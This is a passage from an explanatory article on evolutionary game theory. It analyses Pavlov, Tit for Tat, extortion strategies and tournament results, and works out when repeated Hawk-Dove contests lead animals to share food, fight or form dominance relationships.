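For pairs that are almost certain to meet again, this is 1 − k/b, the value usually given for the strategy. With b = 3 and k = 1, a generous player can overlook two defections in three. Sigmund points out that forgiveness has to be random because an opponent could exploit a regular pattern.

The other remedy is Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). In round 2 of the table, the player that defected by mistake gets 5 and so defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. In round 3 both get 1, so both return to cooperation in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, the player that made the mistake scores 5 + 1 = 6, the same as it would have from mutual cooperation (3 + 3), while its partner scores 1 instead of 6.

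Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported evolutionary simulations with many probabilistic strategies, to which mutation kept adding new ones. Pavlov was unexpectedly successful. It corrects mistakes and also exploits unconditional cooperators. If Pavlov defects against one by accident, it gets T and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than Pavlov players and cannot build up among them by neutral drift, as they can among Tit for Tat players.

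A permanent defector exploits Pavlov in every second round, so Pavlov cannot invade a population of defectors. According to Sigmund, it needs a retaliatory strategy such as Tit for Tat or Grim to take over first. Once established, Pavlov resists invasion by permanent defectors in very long games only if 2R > T + P. In the gift game, the benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost. With the tournament payoffs, both sides of the inequality equal 6, and any chance that the game will end gives the defector the advantage. At w = 0.9, a permanent defector expects 31.1 points against Pavlov, compared with the 30 that Pavlov players expect from each other.

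We calculate that Pavlov can resist defectors in the gift game if w, the chance that a pair meets again, exceeds k/(b − k). When b = 3 and k = 1, this chance must exceed one half, compared with one third for Tit for Tat. Nowak and Sigmund suggested that cooperation in nature may often rest on Pavlov's rule of win-stay, lose-shift. That is plausible where helping takes little from the giver and partners meet often, but less so where it takes a lot.

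### Why no strategy is permanently safe

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that every pure strategy, meaning one that leaves no move to chance, is open to neutral drift, including Tit for Tat, provided that players are likely enough to meet again. For any such strategy, a mutant can behave identically in the resident population but respond differently to some move that residents never make. If another mutant makes that move and the different response earns more, selection favours the first mutant over the resident.

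Tit for Tat itself provides an example. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, always cooperates with Tit for Tat, so the two earn the same. But Tit for Two Tats can spread if mutation keeps producing a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players, which defect in the first round and then copy their opponent's last move. Tit for Tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting, whereas Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection and both players cooperate from round 2. With w = 0.9 and the tournament payoffs, Tit for Tat averages 23.7 points against a suspicious player and Tit for Two Tats averages 27. As Tit for Two Tats spreads, suspicious players begin to increase too, because they average 32 points against it, more than the 30 that Tit for Two Tats players average against one another.

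Sigmund notes that permanent defection is not strictly an ESS of the repeated game either. He suggests using the limit ESS instead, which accounts for mistakes. A strategy is a limit ESS if following it is better than departing from it after every possible outcome, including outcomes that occur only by accident. Tit for Tat fails this test because it retaliates after an opponent's accidental defection. Retaliating earns T and then S over the next two rounds, whereas overlooking the mistake would earn 2R. Pavlov passes whenever 2R > T + P.

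A strategy called Contrite Tit for Tat also passes. A player that defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment without hitting back, and cooperation then resumes. This works for mistakes in carrying out a move but not for mistakes in perception. If a player wrongly believes that its partner has defected, the two end up punishing each other, each believing the other is at fault. An animal could easily misread a rival's movements in this way.

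Sharing can still last a long time in practice, because drift can take many generations and a population can return to cooperation after losing it. But a single cooperative strategy is unlikely to become fixed and stay fixed.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of "zero-determinant" strategies that seemed to threaten cooperation more directly. These strategies depend only on the last round, yet in a very long game they enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the extortionate ones as enforcing a difference between their own payoff and the opponent's.

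With the tournament payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only its opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after both defected. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and the strategy's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 3.73 points a round and the cooperator averages 1.91. An opponent can raise its own payoff by cooperating more, but this raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much.

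Extortion works well in a single pair but badly in a population. Two extortioners soon stop cooperating and get 1 each. So do an extortioner and Tit for Tat, because Tit for Tat's long-run average always matches its opponent's, and the extortioner's rule allows equal payoffs only when both are 1. Tit for Tat players get 3 from one another, so a rare extortioner does poorly among them. The Axelrod-Hamilton condition covers this case because it applies to every possible mutant. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) reported a reply to Press and Dyson which found that their selfish strategy fails over time in an evolving population.

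Later research looked for strategies that can't lose to an opponent and still cooperate fully with their own kind. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search the deterministic strategies that depend on the last three rounds, and found that a tiny fraction of them do both. They report that these "friendly rivals" are evolutionarily robust for any population size and any ratio of benefit to cost. However, their analysis assumes that the game never ends, and an animal using such a strategy would have to remember both players' last three moves.

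### Does Tit for Tat still lead?

Tit for Tat usually wins in a field like Axelrod's. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the original entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs move at random and Axelrod had run it only once. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of Tit for Tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent, so it might have won in 1980 with different random numbers.

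The field was unusually friendly, with cooperation in 75 per cent of moves, because many entrants had read about Tit for Tat's first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and Tit for Tat dropped out of the top ten. They also ran a tournament with 272 strategies. Tit for Tat did not win, which *A new preprint* (2025), a summary on Knight's website, calls unsurprising. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and most of those above it were programs that computers had trained for the game.

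Glynatsi, Knight and Harper's *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024) is the most extensive comparison so far. It covers about 45,600 tournaments, some with mistakes and some with an uncertain ending, each played by a random selection from 195 strategies. No strategy did well everywhere, and plain Tit for Tat was not in the top fifteen for any tournament type. Grim, listed as Grudger, was in the top fifteen when the ending was uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), Tit for Tat typically ranked about a third of the way down in standard tournaments.

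The 2024 results support two of Axelrod's lessons: it usually pays to be nice, at least when there are no mistakes or matches are long, and to reciprocate both cooperation and defection. They contradict his advice against envy and cleverness. The best programs cooperate with strong opponents, exploit weak ones, and adjust to how cooperative the field is. Zero-determinant strategies tend to do badly because they try to exploit every opponent and can't return to cooperation with those that resist.

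These rankings are limited evidence about animals. Several of the winners had trained against many of the same strategies they later met, and a high average score against 194 different programs does not show that a strategy can persist once everyone uses it. An anniversary tournament in 2004 showed how much tournament success can differ from evolutionary success. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another, with some giving up most of their own points to raise a teammate's score, and three of the 60 took the top three places. In nature, the sacrificed players would leave few offspring, so selection would favour such a scheme only among close relatives.

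### What the theory assumes about food

Axelrod's and Nowak's arguments both require a gift to be worth more to the receiver than to the giver. Food often meets this requirement when one animal is hungry and the other has just eaten, because a meal that adds little to a full animal's chances of survival may save a starving one. If the food were worth the same to both, b would equal k, and giving would not be worthwhile however likely the animals were to meet again, because the rule w > k/b would require a probability greater than 1. The roles also have to reverse from time to time, since an animal that is never short of food gains nothing from a partner's willingness to repay it.

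The theory also assumes that both players face the same T, R, P and S, so each has as much to gain from cooperation as the other and can punish a defection equally well. Unlike computer programs, animals can differ in strength, and a strong one may have little to fear from a weak partner's retaliation. When two rivals reach food that neither owns, half of it may be worth the same to either. They then gain from cooperating only by avoiding a fight, a benefit that the gift model leaves out.

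## When does repeated contact make equal rivals share?

We put the Hawk-Dove payoffs into the repeated game to see when avoiding a fight is enough reason to share. For equally strong animals, taking everything is worth T = 1, splitting R = 1/2, fighting P = (1 − C)/2 and yielding S = 0. We keep C below 1, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Snowdrift. The calculations are ours except where we name a source.

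### Deterring an attack

Suppose everyone plays Grim, sharing until the opponent attacks and then fighting at every later meeting. An attacker gains 1/2 at once, because it takes the whole item instead of half. Each later fight leaves it C/2 worse off than a split would have. The pair can expect w/(1 − w) further meetings, so attacking does not pay if

(C/2) × w/(1 − w) ≥ 1/2, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/(1 + C).

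In other words, the two must expect at least 1/C more meetings.

| Cost of a fight, C | Lowest w at which Grim is stable | Average number of meetings at that w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.1 |

The threat of retaliation deters attacks more when fighting does more harm (a larger C). The attacker gains the same half item whatever C is, but loses more in each retaliatory fight as C grows. When C is 0.1, each fight leaves the attacker only 0.05 worse off than sharing would, so it takes ten fights to cancel out the gain from one attack.

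Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, reach the same threshold but define w as the chance that an animal already knows its opponent's strategy, from experience or from watching it with others. Their Tit for Tat players share with strangers and known sharers, but fight known Hawks. An animal that has seen a rival attack others can protect itself at their first meeting, so sharing is possible among animals that meet each other less often than the table requires.

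The threshold applies to a population that already shares. A lone Grim player can't spread among permanent Hawks, just as a lone Tit for Tat player can't spread among defectors in the gift game, but Ale and colleagues show how relatives could help it get established. Suppose a fraction r of each animal's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. With C = 0.5, the payoffs Ale and colleagues use imply that r must exceed 50 per cent for sharers to invade if animals never know their opponents. If animals know their opponents 90 per cent of the time, an r of about 9 per cent is enough.

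A high chance of meeting again may not be enough for sharing if an animal gives little weight to later food. If a pair has a 0.9 chance of meeting again and each animal values the next meal at 70 per cent of the present one, the effective w is 0.63, which is too low for Grim when C is 0.5. Stevens and Stephens (2004) describe earlier experiments in which blue jays played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for food. The jays cooperated only when a trained partner played Tit for Tat and the food accumulated before they could eat it, which made them discount later rewards less. Such discounting affects what an individual learns to do, but it matters less for an inherited strategy, because later meals also contribute to fitness if the animal lives to eat them.

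### The alternating mutant

Tit for Tat is more forgiving than Grim, but in the Hawk-Dove game a mutant that alternates between attacking and yielding can exploit it. Tit for Tat can keep this mutant out only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). With an exact split, this fraction is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, and w is always below 1, so Tit for Tat cannot keep the mutant out.

Against Tit for Tat, the mutant earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Because it takes the first turn, its total is 2/(1 + w) times that of steady sharing. This advantage is 5.3 per cent at w = 0.9, but only 0.25 per cent at w = 0.995, the value Hall and colleagues use in their simulations.

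Such a small advantage is nearly harmless with this particular mutant, because two alternating animals fight at every second meeting and so do badly once they are common. Alternating animals stop spreading when they make up (1 − w)/C of the population. For C = 0.5, that is 20 per cent at w = 0.9 and 1 per cent at w = 0.995. At w = 0.995, about 98 per cent of pairs would still share every time.

A slightly different mutant is more dangerous. It attacks at the first meeting, and after that only if it yielded the time before. It takes turns with Tit for Tat, as the first mutant does, but two of these mutants fight once and then share. If C is below 1/(1 + w), or about one half when pairs meet often, this mutant replaces Tit for Tat completely. Permanent Hawks can then invade, because the new residents let them take the whole item at every second meeting. A 0.25 per cent advantage can therefore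 lead to a population of Hawks.

Grim stops both mutants because it never gives an attacker another chance to share or take turns. A shorter punishment, such as answering each attack by playing Hawk at the next two meetings, can also work. A mutant that attacks once and then yields twice gets 1 item in three rounds, whereas sharing would have given it 1.5. The two-round punishment is stable if w is at least 0.62 and also meets Grim's threshold. But after a single mistake, two animals using it retaliate against each other's retaliation and never stop fighting.

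Pavlov, which recovers from mistakes quickly, can't replace either of them here. A permanent Hawk takes the whole item from Pavlov at one meeting and fights it at the next, averaging (3 − C)/4 per meeting. This is more than 1/2 whenever C is below 1, so Pavlov can't keep Hawks out however often the animals meet.

Tit for Tat has one advantage in this game. Retaliation after a mistake does not at first lower the pair's average payoff, because each animal takes every second item, which is worth as much on average as splitting them all. Only another mistake can turn this alternation into a series of fights. In a very long relationship with rare mistakes, each Tit for Tat player loses an average of C/8 per meeting, while each Grim player loses C/2 per meeting after the first mistake.

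### When half an item is worth more than half

The alternating mutant's success depends on the assumption that half an item is worth exactly half as much as a whole one. If half an item is worth 0.6 instead, Tit for Tat's second threshold falls from 1 to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so it can keep out the alternating mutant if pairs meet at least three times on average. The first threshold, against permanent Hawks, also falls, from 1/(1 + C) to 0.8/(1 + C). To stop the alternating mutant, half an item must be worth at least 1/(1 + w), which is only 0.526 at w = 0.9 and 0.501 at w = 0.995. Among animals that meet hundreds of times, Tit for Tat can therefore keep the mutant out given almost any tendency for the first mouthfuls to matter more than the last.

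Half an item is likely to be worth more than half the value of the whole when a hungry animal needs some food to survive the night, or when one animal can't finish the item. It can also be worth less, perhaps because each animal must spend time opening its own piece. If it is worth only 0.4, the chance of meeting again would have to reach 1.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

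Foraging experiments give some indirect evidence. Bateson (2002) describes a typical choice between an option that always provides three seeds and one that provides none or six with equal probability. These options resemble splitting every item and getting all or nothing. Most of the animals tested preferred one or the other, depending partly on their energy reserves. An animal that prefers the steady three seeds is behaving as if three seeds were worth more than half as much as six. But a preference doesn't measure survival or offspring, so we can't calculate R from these choices.

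### Taking turns

If the alternating mutant's opponent also benefits from alternating, the pair has found another way to divide the food. Two animals could take turns from the start and fight for ever if either attacked out of turn. The one due to yield could attack now, but it would get a fight, since its rival is already playing Hawk. If it yields, it gets nothing now and the whole item next time. Yielding is at least as good if

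w/(1 − w²) ≥ P/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (1 − C)/(1 + C).

This threshold is always lower than the threshold for splitting, because an animal that attacks out of turn has to fight for the item at once, while one that attacks a sharing partner takes the whole item without resistance.

In the same way, repeated contact makes it easier to maintain the rule that the first arrival keeps the food. When animals meet only once, the rule requires C above 1. When they meet repeatedly, with each arriving first half the time and a breach leading to permanent fighting, it requires only w ≥ 1 − C. The table gives the lowest w for each arrangement.

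| Cost of a fight, C | Splitting every item | First arrival takes the item | Strict turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

To take turns, however, the animals must settle who goes first. At w = 0.9, the first animal expects about half an item more than the second, and if both claim the first turn, they fight. Splitting avoids this problem, and it is better for both animals if half an item is worth more than half as much as a whole one. Turn-taking is more plausible for food that animals can't divide, or where arrival or position gives them a cue about who goes first.

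Repeated contact therefore makes several peaceful arrangements possible but does not determine which one a population will reach. Hall and colleagues refer to the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show that a very large class of strategies can be in equilibrium when the future matters enough. Permanent fighting is also an equilibrium here, but permanent dominance is not when rivals are evenly matched and C is below 1, because the subordinate gets nothing by yielding and (1 − C)/2 by fighting back. If one animal takes a whole item from its equal, the two may be taking turns, and a biologist would need to follow them through several contests to find out.

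### The Forager's Dilemma

Dubois and Giraldeau (2003), in *The Forager's Dilemma*, applied a repeated Hawk-Dove game to animals that feed in groups, where several rivals may compete for several patches of food. They noted that many such animals share clumps of food without overt aggression, although Hawk-Dove models had predicted only how often they should fight. They attributed the models' failure to predict sharing partly to their focus on a single contest, when group members usually meet repeatedly over newly found food.

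Their model predicts that animals in a situation like the Prisoner's Dilemma should share without aggression if enough clumps are available at once and competitors are relatively few. The two-animal game suggests why the number of competitors matters. Suppose an animal expects 99 more contests, spread evenly over its companions. Grim requires at least 1/C further meetings with each of them, so the animal can have up to 49 companions if C = 0.5, but only 9 if C = 0.1. In a larger group, each pair meets too rarely for retaliation to deter an attack.

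The number of clumps of food may matter because it affects how easily a loser can replace what it lost. If another clump is nearby, winning this one is worth less, so the same injury is larger relative to the gain. C is therefore higher, and Grim can keep sharing stable at a lower w.

Models without repeated play between partners show how much the result depends on repetition. *Distraction Sneakers Decrease the Expected Level of Aggression within Groups* (Dubois, Giraldeau and colleagues, 2004) models a group in which one animal finds a clump of food and eats a small part before the others arrive. Hawks then fight over the remainder, Doves leave if any Hawk is present, and "sneakers" feed while the Hawks fight. Sneakers make fighting less profitable, but no conditions in the model lead to a group without Hawks. If every other animal is peaceful, a single Hawk can take all the remaining food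 without a fight, and no other animal punishes it later.

The effect of group size also differs between the models. In the sneaker model, a larger group contains a smaller proportion of Hawks, because every Hawk has to fight more opponents. Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, predict that more clumps should mean less aggression, as in the repeated game. They also predict that aggression increases with the density of competitors if they fight in pairs, but rises and then falls if several can challenge for the same clump. Counting fights in groups of different sizes is therefore a poor test of whether animals share because they expect to meet again. Varying how often the same individuals meet, while keeping the group size and food supply constant, would be more informative.

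### Richer clumps and risk

Dubois and Giraldeau predict that the effect of a clump's richness (the number of food items in it) on aggression depends on how animals respond to risk. If only the average gain matters, aggression should increase with richness. This fits Grim's threshold if the cost of a fight doesn't rise with the amount of food. Suppose a fight costs each animal the equivalent of one food item. In a clump of 4 items, C is 2/4 = 0.5 and sharing requires a w of 0.67. In a clump of 20 items, C is 0.1 and the required w is 0.91.

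But an aggressive animal's gain varies more than a peaceful animal's. In the clump of 4, a fighter gets either 3 items or −1, an average of 1. In the clump of 20, it gets 19 or −1, an average of 9. The average is nine times as large, but the variance (the spread of the outcomes) is 25 times as large. Two sharers would each be sure of 2 items in the first clump and 10 in the second. An animal that dislikes variance may therefore find a small clump not worth fighting over and a large one too risky. Dubois and Giraldeau predict that if animals respond to variance, aggression will peak at clumps of intermediate richness.

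They also consider animals that respond to the coefficient of variation, which is the spread relative to the average. They predict that aggression among these animals decreases steadily as clumps become richer. The two-animal example doesn't produce this result, because the fighter's coefficient of variation falls from 2 to about 1.1 between the small clump and the large one. The prediction must therefore depend on other features of the group game.

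Four years later, the same two researchers proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on repeated meetings. In *Food sharing among retaliators* (Dubois and Giraldeau, 2007), the finder of a clump of food can fight back in the same contest if a newcomer attacks. Retaliation was enough to predict widespread sharing at clumps of intermediate richness. Sharing was stable over a wider range when clumps varied in quality and the finder and the newcomer had different information about them.

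| Assumption | Predicted effect of richer clumps |
|---|---|
| Repeated game, only average gain matters | Aggression increases |
| Repeated game, animals respond to variance | Aggression peaks at intermediate richness |
| Repeated game, animals respond to the coefficient of variation | Aggression decreases |
| Finder retaliates in the same contest | Sharing is widespread at intermediate richness |

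The second and fourth predictions are nearly opposite, so an experiment with poor, medium and rich clumps could distinguish them. The repeated game is harder to refute, because some form of risk sensitivity is compatible with almost any trend. It becomes testable if researchers measure the animals' response to risk separately. The retaliation model makes fewer demands on animals, which don't need to recognise one another or remember earlier contests.

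### Repeated contests with new opponents

An animal can also play the Hawk-Dove game many times against a different opponent each time. It then has no reason to share in the hope of being treated well later, but it still has reason to avoid injury, because a wounded animal misses later chances to feed.

This use of repetition differs from Axelrod's. Hall and colleagues group *Evolutionarily stable strategies in the repeated hawk-dove game* (Houston and McNamara, 1991) with models in which winners and losers end up with unequal amounts, rather than with models of cooperation. In *John Maynard Smith and the importance of consistency in evolutionary game theory* (2006), Houston and McNamara later raised a general objection to studying a contest in isolation, which is that payoffs a modeller simply assumes may be inconsistent with the players' own future behaviour and with the behaviour of the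 rest of the population.

*The Hawk-Dove game as an average-cost problem* (McNamara et al., 1991) presents a related model in which animals compete for a sequence of food items and can base their actions on their energy reserves. The costs an animal faces depend on how aggressive the rest of the population is, so the cost of a fight, C, is a result of the model and can change as the population evolves.

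Suppose that animals meet a new opponent over each item, that the loser of a fight has a 20 per cent chance of dying, and that every other animal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving to the next contest. A loser that dies forfeits all the food it would have obtained later. Two outcomes are stable. In one, about 11 per cent of animals are Hawks, an animal expects about 44 items over its life, and C is 8.8. In the other, all animals are Hawks, each expects only 4.6 items, and C is 0.91. Losing a fight reduces an animal's expected food by nearly ten times as much in the population with few Hawks, because its members have more future meals to lose.

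In a version by Geritz, the winner of a fight goes on to another opponent, while the loser misses every contest until it has healed. If an animal has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round and an injured one has a 10 per cent chance of recovering, his formula gives Hawks about 9 items each over their lives, while a population of Doves would get 50 each. Hawk is still the only ESS, however slowly losers heal, because a lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing. Hawks can also invade a population of Doves, despite the Doves' larger total, because a Hawk that takes food from one Dove meets a different one next time, which has no reason to fight back.

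## How unequal can two rivals be before sharing fails?

Equal rivals can share because each loses by provoking the other. If one animal usually wins, it may have little to fear from retaliation, and the other may do better to give way than to fight back. Hall and colleagues built a single version of the Hawk-Dove game to explain when an unequal pair shares, when it keeps fighting and when it settles into a dominance relationship.

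### Separate costs and uneven odds

The same two animals play the Hawk-Dove game repeatedly. In each fight, the stronger animal wins with probability p, and fighting reduces the winner's payoff by cW and the loser's by cL. The odds stay the same at every meeting, so an animal that never eats doesn't become weaker. Neither animal owns the food beforehand, and in the version described here, both know p before they start.

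Losers usually suffer more harm than winners. In the staged contests reported in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, losers averaged 61 skin lesions from bites, compared with 32 for winners.

Let g = 1 − cW + cL, the difference between the payoff for winning a fight and the payoff for losing one. The expected fight payoffs given earlier then shorten to

pg − cL for the stronger animal, and
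(1 − p)g − cL for the weaker.

The two rivals' payoffs from a fight always add up to 1 − C. An unequal pair therefore wastes no more by fighting than an equal one, but as p rises, the stronger animal's payoff rises and the weaker's falls by the same amount.

### Five kinds of contest

An animal that expects less than 0 from a fight is in a Snowdrift game, and one that expects between 0 and 1/2 is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An animal that expects more than 1/2 is in Deadlock, where it does better by fighting than by sharing. The two animals can't both be in Deadlock, because their expected payoffs from a fight add up to less than 1, so five combinations of games are possible.

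| Stronger animal's game | Weaker animal's game | Outcome if both play PD Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Sharing |
| Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma | Fighting at every meeting after the first |
| Deadlock | Snowdrift | Dominance |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Dominance |
| Snowdrift | Snowdrift | Dominance |

PD Tit for Tat was the only single strategy that resisted invasion at all three cost levels in Hall and colleagues' tournaments. An animal using it plays Tit for Tat if it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and its rival would fight back. It always plays Hawk if it prefers a fight to sharing, or if a weaker rival would yield. It always plays Dove if it is the weaker animal and expects to lose more than it gains by fighting.

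The following examples, which are our calculations, show each combination from both sides. Winning costs 0.1 in all of them.

Suppose the loser of a fight gets a payoff of −0.2 and the stronger animal wins 55 per cent of fights. The stronger animal expects a payoff of 0.405 from a fight and the weaker expects 0.295. Both would fight back against a Hawk, but both get more by sharing, so each can deter the other.

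If the stronger animal wins 75 per cent of fights instead, it gains an average of 0.625 of an item per fight and the weaker gains 0.075. The weaker animal still does slightly better by fighting back than by submitting, but its retaliation no longer deters the stronger, which prefers a fight to half the food. They therefore keep fighting and waste 0.3 of an item each time. Both would do better if the stronger took the whole item at three of every four meetings and yielded it at the fourth, because they would then average 0.75 and 0.25. PD Tit for Tat has no rule for such unequal turns.

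If the stronger animal has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight, its expected payoff from fighting is 0.79 and the weaker animal's is −0.09. The stronger therefore wants to fight and the weaker wants to avoid it, but both do better with a dominance relationship than by fighting.

Now suppose losing costs 0.6 and the stronger animal wins 70 per cent of fights. The stronger animal expects 0.45 from a fight, slightly less than it would get by sharing, so retaliation would deter it if the weaker animal carried it out. But the weaker animal expects −0.15 from a fight, so it loses by retaliating. Under PD Tit for Tat it gives way and gets nothing, although other strategies might respond differently. Sharing fails here because the weaker animal's threat to retaliate isn't credible.

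Finally, suppose losing a fight has a payoff of −1.2 and the stronger animal wins 55% of the time. The expected payoff from fighting is −0.045 for the stronger animal and −0.255 for the weaker, so each would yield if it knew the other was going to attack. Grewal and colleagues note that either animal can then be the one to yield. Under PD Tit for Tat, relative strength determines which one yields, much as order of arrival does under the Bourgeois strategy.

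A single round of this last game also has an equilibrium in which both animals mix Hawk and Dove. Each must mix so that its rival has the same expected payoff from either move, so the weaker animal plays Hawk more often (92 per cent) than the stronger one (66 per cent). Hall and colleagues print these two probabilities the wrong way round. By Selten's theorem, such a mixture can't be an ESS when the animals know which of them is stronger.

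### The limit on inequality

Under PD Tit for Tat, a pair shares only if the weaker animal expects more than 0 from a fight and the stronger expects less than 1/2. The weaker animal's condition is

(1 − p)g − cL > 0, which simplifies to p < (1 − cW)/g,

and the stronger animal's is

pg − cL < 1/2, which simplifies to p < (1/2 + cL)/g.

Both must hold, so sharing requires

**p < the smaller of (1/2 + cL) and (1 − cW), divided by (1 − cW + cL).**

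When fighting does little harm (C below 1/2), the smaller quantity is 1/2 + cL, and sharing fails because the stronger animal starts to prefer fighting. When fighting does more harm (C above 1/2), the smaller quantity is 1 − cW, and sharing fails because the weaker animal does better by giving up the resource than by fighting back.

For example, with cW = 0.1 and cL = 0.2, the weaker animal will fight back if p is below 0.9/1.1, or 0.818. The stronger animal prefers sharing only if p is below 0.7/1.1, or 0.636. Pairs therefore share below 0.636, keep fighting between the two limits, and form dominance relationships above 0.818. Hall and colleagues' appendix gives equivalent limits as distances of p from 1/2, but it prints the upper and lower limits of the fighting range in reverse order, so no pair could fall within the range as printed.

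All win probabilities are equally common in Hall and colleagues' main simulations. The table uses the same assumption and keeps cW at 0.1. It also gives the largest ratio of fighting abilities at which a pair shares, calculated from the ratio rule for p (the stronger animal's ability divided by the sum of both animals' abilities).

| Loser's cost, cL | Total cost, C | Sharing requires p below | Ratio of abilities below | Pairs that share | Pairs that fight on | Dominance |
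|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.565 | 1.30 | 13% | 83% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.636 | 1.75 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.692 | 2.25 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 1.50 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.529 | 1.13 | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | none | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The simulations used loser's costs of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. The other rows and all the percentages are our calculations.

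### What "low cost" means

Hall and colleagues summarise their result by saying that sharing is stable only when the cost of fighting is low and the rivals have similar fighting abilities. However, a lower cost does not always mean more sharing. In the table, raising the loser's cost from 0.02 to 0.4 almost triples the proportion of pairs that share.

When all win probabilities are equally common, the proportion that share is C/g if C is below 1/2 and (1 − C)/g if C is between 1/2 and 1. If either cW or cL is held constant, this proportion peaks at C = 1/2, where a fight destroys half the value of the food. "Low" therefore means that the total cost of a fight is less than the food is worth.

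The outcomes fall into three bands:

- **C below 1/2.** Sharing, continual fighting and dominance can all occur, depending on how unequal the pair is.
- **C between 1/2 and 1.** Similar rivals share and less similar ones form dominance relationships. No pair keeps fighting, because by the time the stronger animal prefers a fight to sharing, the weaker prefers yielding to a fight.
- **C above 1.** Only dominance occurs, however small the difference in strength.

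Sharing between unequal rivals disappears as the harm from fighting approaches zero. With cW = 0.01 and cL = 0.02, a pair shares only if one animal is less than about 6 per cent stronger than the other. If fighting did no harm, the stronger animal would win a fraction p of the food by fighting, which is more than the half it would get by sharing, so the pair would fight over every item. Frequent meetings can protect sharing between equal rivals even when fights do little harm, but no number of meetings is enough between unequal rivals when the harm is very small, because the stronger animal benefits from each fight.

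At the other end, the proportion of pairs that share falls gradually to zero as C approaches 1, and is only 6 per cent at C = 0.9. But a small change in cost can still make a large difference to a particular pair. Two almost equal rivals each get half the food when C is just below 1, whereas the slightly stronger one gets all of it when C is just above 1.

Whether rivals share depends on how the total cost (C) is divided between winner and loser, as well as on its size. When C = 0.8, if the winner's cost is 0.1 and the loser's is 0.7, rivals share up to an ability ratio of about 1.3, and 12.5 per cent of pairs do so. If the winner's cost is 0.6 and the loser's is 0.2, perhaps because a long fight exhausts the winner, the ratio rises to 2 and a third of pairs share. The difference between winning and losing (g) is 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so a given advantage in strength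 separates the two animals' payoffs less. Hall and colleagues concentrated on cases where the winner's cost is less than half the value of the food, in which behaviour varies more with p.

### How similar is similar enough?

The largest ratio in the table, 2.25, is a ratio of fighting abilities. It can correspond to a smaller ratio of body sizes, because small differences in size can have large effects on who wins. *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species* found that where one species won at least 80 per cent of contests, it was on average 57 per cent heavier than the other. Under the ratio rule, winning 80 per cent of fights requires four times the rival's fighting ability, so fighting ability would have to increase roughly as the cube of weight to fit these figures.

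If the same relationship held within a species, the limits of 1.5, 1.75 and 2.25 would correspond to one rival being about 15, 20 and 30 per cent heavier than the other. These percentages are very rough because they are based on averages across pairs of species, which differ in much besides weight, and because in 13 per cent of the lopsided pairs the dominant species was not the larger one.

The number of pairs within the limit depends on how much a population's members vary in fighting ability, and the simulations may underestimate that number by assuming too much variation. They treat all win probabilities as equally common, which would be true if fighting ability had an exponential distribution, with many weak animals and a few very strong ones. In 40 per cent of random pairs from such a population, one animal has more than four times the other's ability. Adult males of one species, or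 young of the same age, are probably more alike than that.

Hall and colleagues also ran their tournaments with a distribution in which close matches are more common, and found qualitatively similar results. However, the same strategies can do well under both distributions while the amount of sharing differs considerably. We calculate that the proportion of pairs that share rises from 27 to 40 per cent when the loser's cost is 0.2, from 38 to 55 per cent when it is 0.4, and from 20 to 30 per cent when it is 0.6. If the standard deviation of fighting ability is only 20 per cent of its average, the proportions are about 95, 99 and 85 per cent, assuming a gamma distribution, the family from which the simulations' distributions derive.

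Dominance is stable over a much wider range of conditions than sharing, but a population of similar animals with moderately costly fights could still consist almost entirely of sharing pairs. Above C = 1, however, greater similarity makes no difference, because even a tiny advantage decides who takes the food.

### Hunger, injury and the number of meetings

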